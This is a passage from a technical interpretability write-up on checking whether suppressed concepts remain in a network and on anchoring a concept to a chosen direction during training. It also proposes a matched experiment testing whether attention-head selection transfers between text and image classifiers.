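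To check whether suppressing a concept removed it, researchers can train a new probe on what remains. If the probe finds the concept, the information is still there, though the model may not use it. If it doesn't, a more powerful probe might. Researchers can also train the model briefly on new examples of the concept. If it learns the concept much faster than a model that never had it, some of the original information probably survived.

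#### Deciding in advance where a concept goes

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, which they presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, avoid the search by choosing a concept's location before training. For a few labelled examples, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$1 - \hat{z} \cdot \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{v}$ is the chosen direction. The penalty is zero when the two point the same way. Another penalty, applied to all examples, keeps activations from crowding together.

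They tested this on small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They assigned red to the first number, using about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064. The table shows how much the reconstruction error rose after each intervention, where an error of about 0.33 is what a random colour would give for red:

| Training | Intervention | Red | Cyan | Lime and purple |
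|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attract red to its direction | Suppress red during use | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attract red to its direction | Zero the weights for that number | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Also push all colours away from it | Zero the weights for that number | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, deleting red also destroyed cyan, its opposite, because training had not prevented the network from using the same number for both. Pushing every colour away from that number early in training and attracting red to it later reserved it for red.

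The figures come from the most selective network on the best trade-off curve from 60 training runs, so they show what the method can achieve rather than its typical result. Across all the runs, deletion was less consistently selective than suppression.

Fraser and Wielopolski note that even after successful deletion, red inputs could produce unusually small activations before rescaling, which might reveal that something is missing. An error near the random level therefore shows that the network can no longer reconstruct red, but some trace of red may remain.

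Nobody has shown that anchoring works in a transformer. The post lists open questions, including whether a concept could bypass its assigned place through the residual stream or attention to other tokens. The penalties act on vectors, so in principle they could work for both text and images. A more immediate use might be testing search methods. Researchers could train a small vision transformer with "red" in a known direction, then check whether SAMD finds the heads that write to it.

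### A matched experiment

A single experiment could meet all these requirements by comparing a text classifier with an image classifier of the same size, both trained on the same 50 classes (ten kinds of object, each in five colours). For example, the image classifier would receive a photograph of a red car, and the text classifier would receive a description of one.

| | Text classifier | Image classifier |
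|---|---|---|
| Network | 12 layers of 12 heads, two-way attention, CLS token | the same |
| Input | 49 word tokens | 49 patches |
| Altered input | different colour word | recoloured object |
| Concept vector | class row, then difference of means | the same |
| Heads selected | $K = 3$, from 200 training examples | the same |
| Scaling factor | $s$ from 1 to −1, including 0 | the same |

It would be better to train both networks from scratch with the vision transformer's design than to use BERT as the text model. BERT is convenient, but it rescales the residual stream after each addition, so its final vector isn't a simple sum of what the heads add. The descriptions should use varied words, such as "scarlet" and "hatchback", with some reserved for testing. Researchers should adjust the difficulty until both classifiers are about equally accurate, because a classifier whose top answer leads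 by a wide margin needs more suppression before that answer changes.

Each class needs about 500 test examples. At 80% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points per class, compared with 5.7 for the 50 images per class in ImageNet's validation set. Training five classifiers of each type from different random starts would show how much results vary when the domain stays the same.

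For each class, researchers would compare the three selected heads with random sets of three from the same layers. If all three are in the last layer, the nine other heads there form 84 sets, few enough to test them all. With 50 classes, a 5% threshold would produce two or three false successes, so the main test should use the average over all classes.

Suppressing heads in an untrained network can't lower its accuracy much, because it already gets almost everything wrong. Researchers could instead freeze random weights in every layer and train only the class rows. If three heads matter just as much in these networks, the concentration of importance comes from the architecture or the search method, not from what the layers learned.

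The grid of objects and colours also makes it possible to tell what the selected heads represent. Suppose the target is "red car" and the heads are switched off. The losses in accuracy should depend on what those heads carry:

| Classes | Number | If the heads carry "red car" | If they carry "red" | If they carry "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 1 | large | large | large |
| Cars in other colours | 4 | small | small | large |
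| Other red objects | 9 | small | large | small |
| Everything else | 36 | small | small | small |

To test completeness, researchers would then train a new probe to find red cars in what remains. They would compare the results at $s = 0$ and $s = -1$, because reversing a head leaves its information in place.

### What the outcomes would mean

The claim that the *method* transfers would gain support if the selected heads lowered accuracy on the target class more than the random sets did, in both domains and in most training runs, and if this effect were larger than in the networks with frozen random layers. If this happened only for text, the method would have failed to transfer, regardless of what the two classifiers have in common.

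For *organisation*, researchers would also have to increase $K$ until accuracy on the target class halved, and compare the number and depth of the heads this takes, because fixing $K$ at 3 sets the number of heads in advance. Similar numbers, similar depths and the same pattern of harm to neighbouring classes would support the claim, as long as text and image classifiers differed no more than two classifiers of the same kind do. The result should hold for both kinds of concept vector, since class rows favour late heads.

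Neither of these results would show that a *mechanism* transfers. The classifier might identify the colour and the object separately and then combine them, or it might recognise each of the 50 combinations directly. To test this, researchers would take the activations that seem to store colour when the classifier processes a blue bus and insert them while it processes a red car. If the classifier handles colour and object separately, its answer should become "blue car". If it recognises whole combinations, its answer should stay "red car", change to "blue bus" or become something unrelated.

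If linear maps worked for both text and images on combinations they had not seen, and failed on untrained networks, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. The shared mechanism would still be coarse, because two classifiers could both separate colour from object but detect colour in different ways. If linear maps worked only for text, that would suggest different algorithms, unless a slightly more flexible map also worked for images and passed the same checks. In that case, the classifiers might share the algorithm but store its variables differently.
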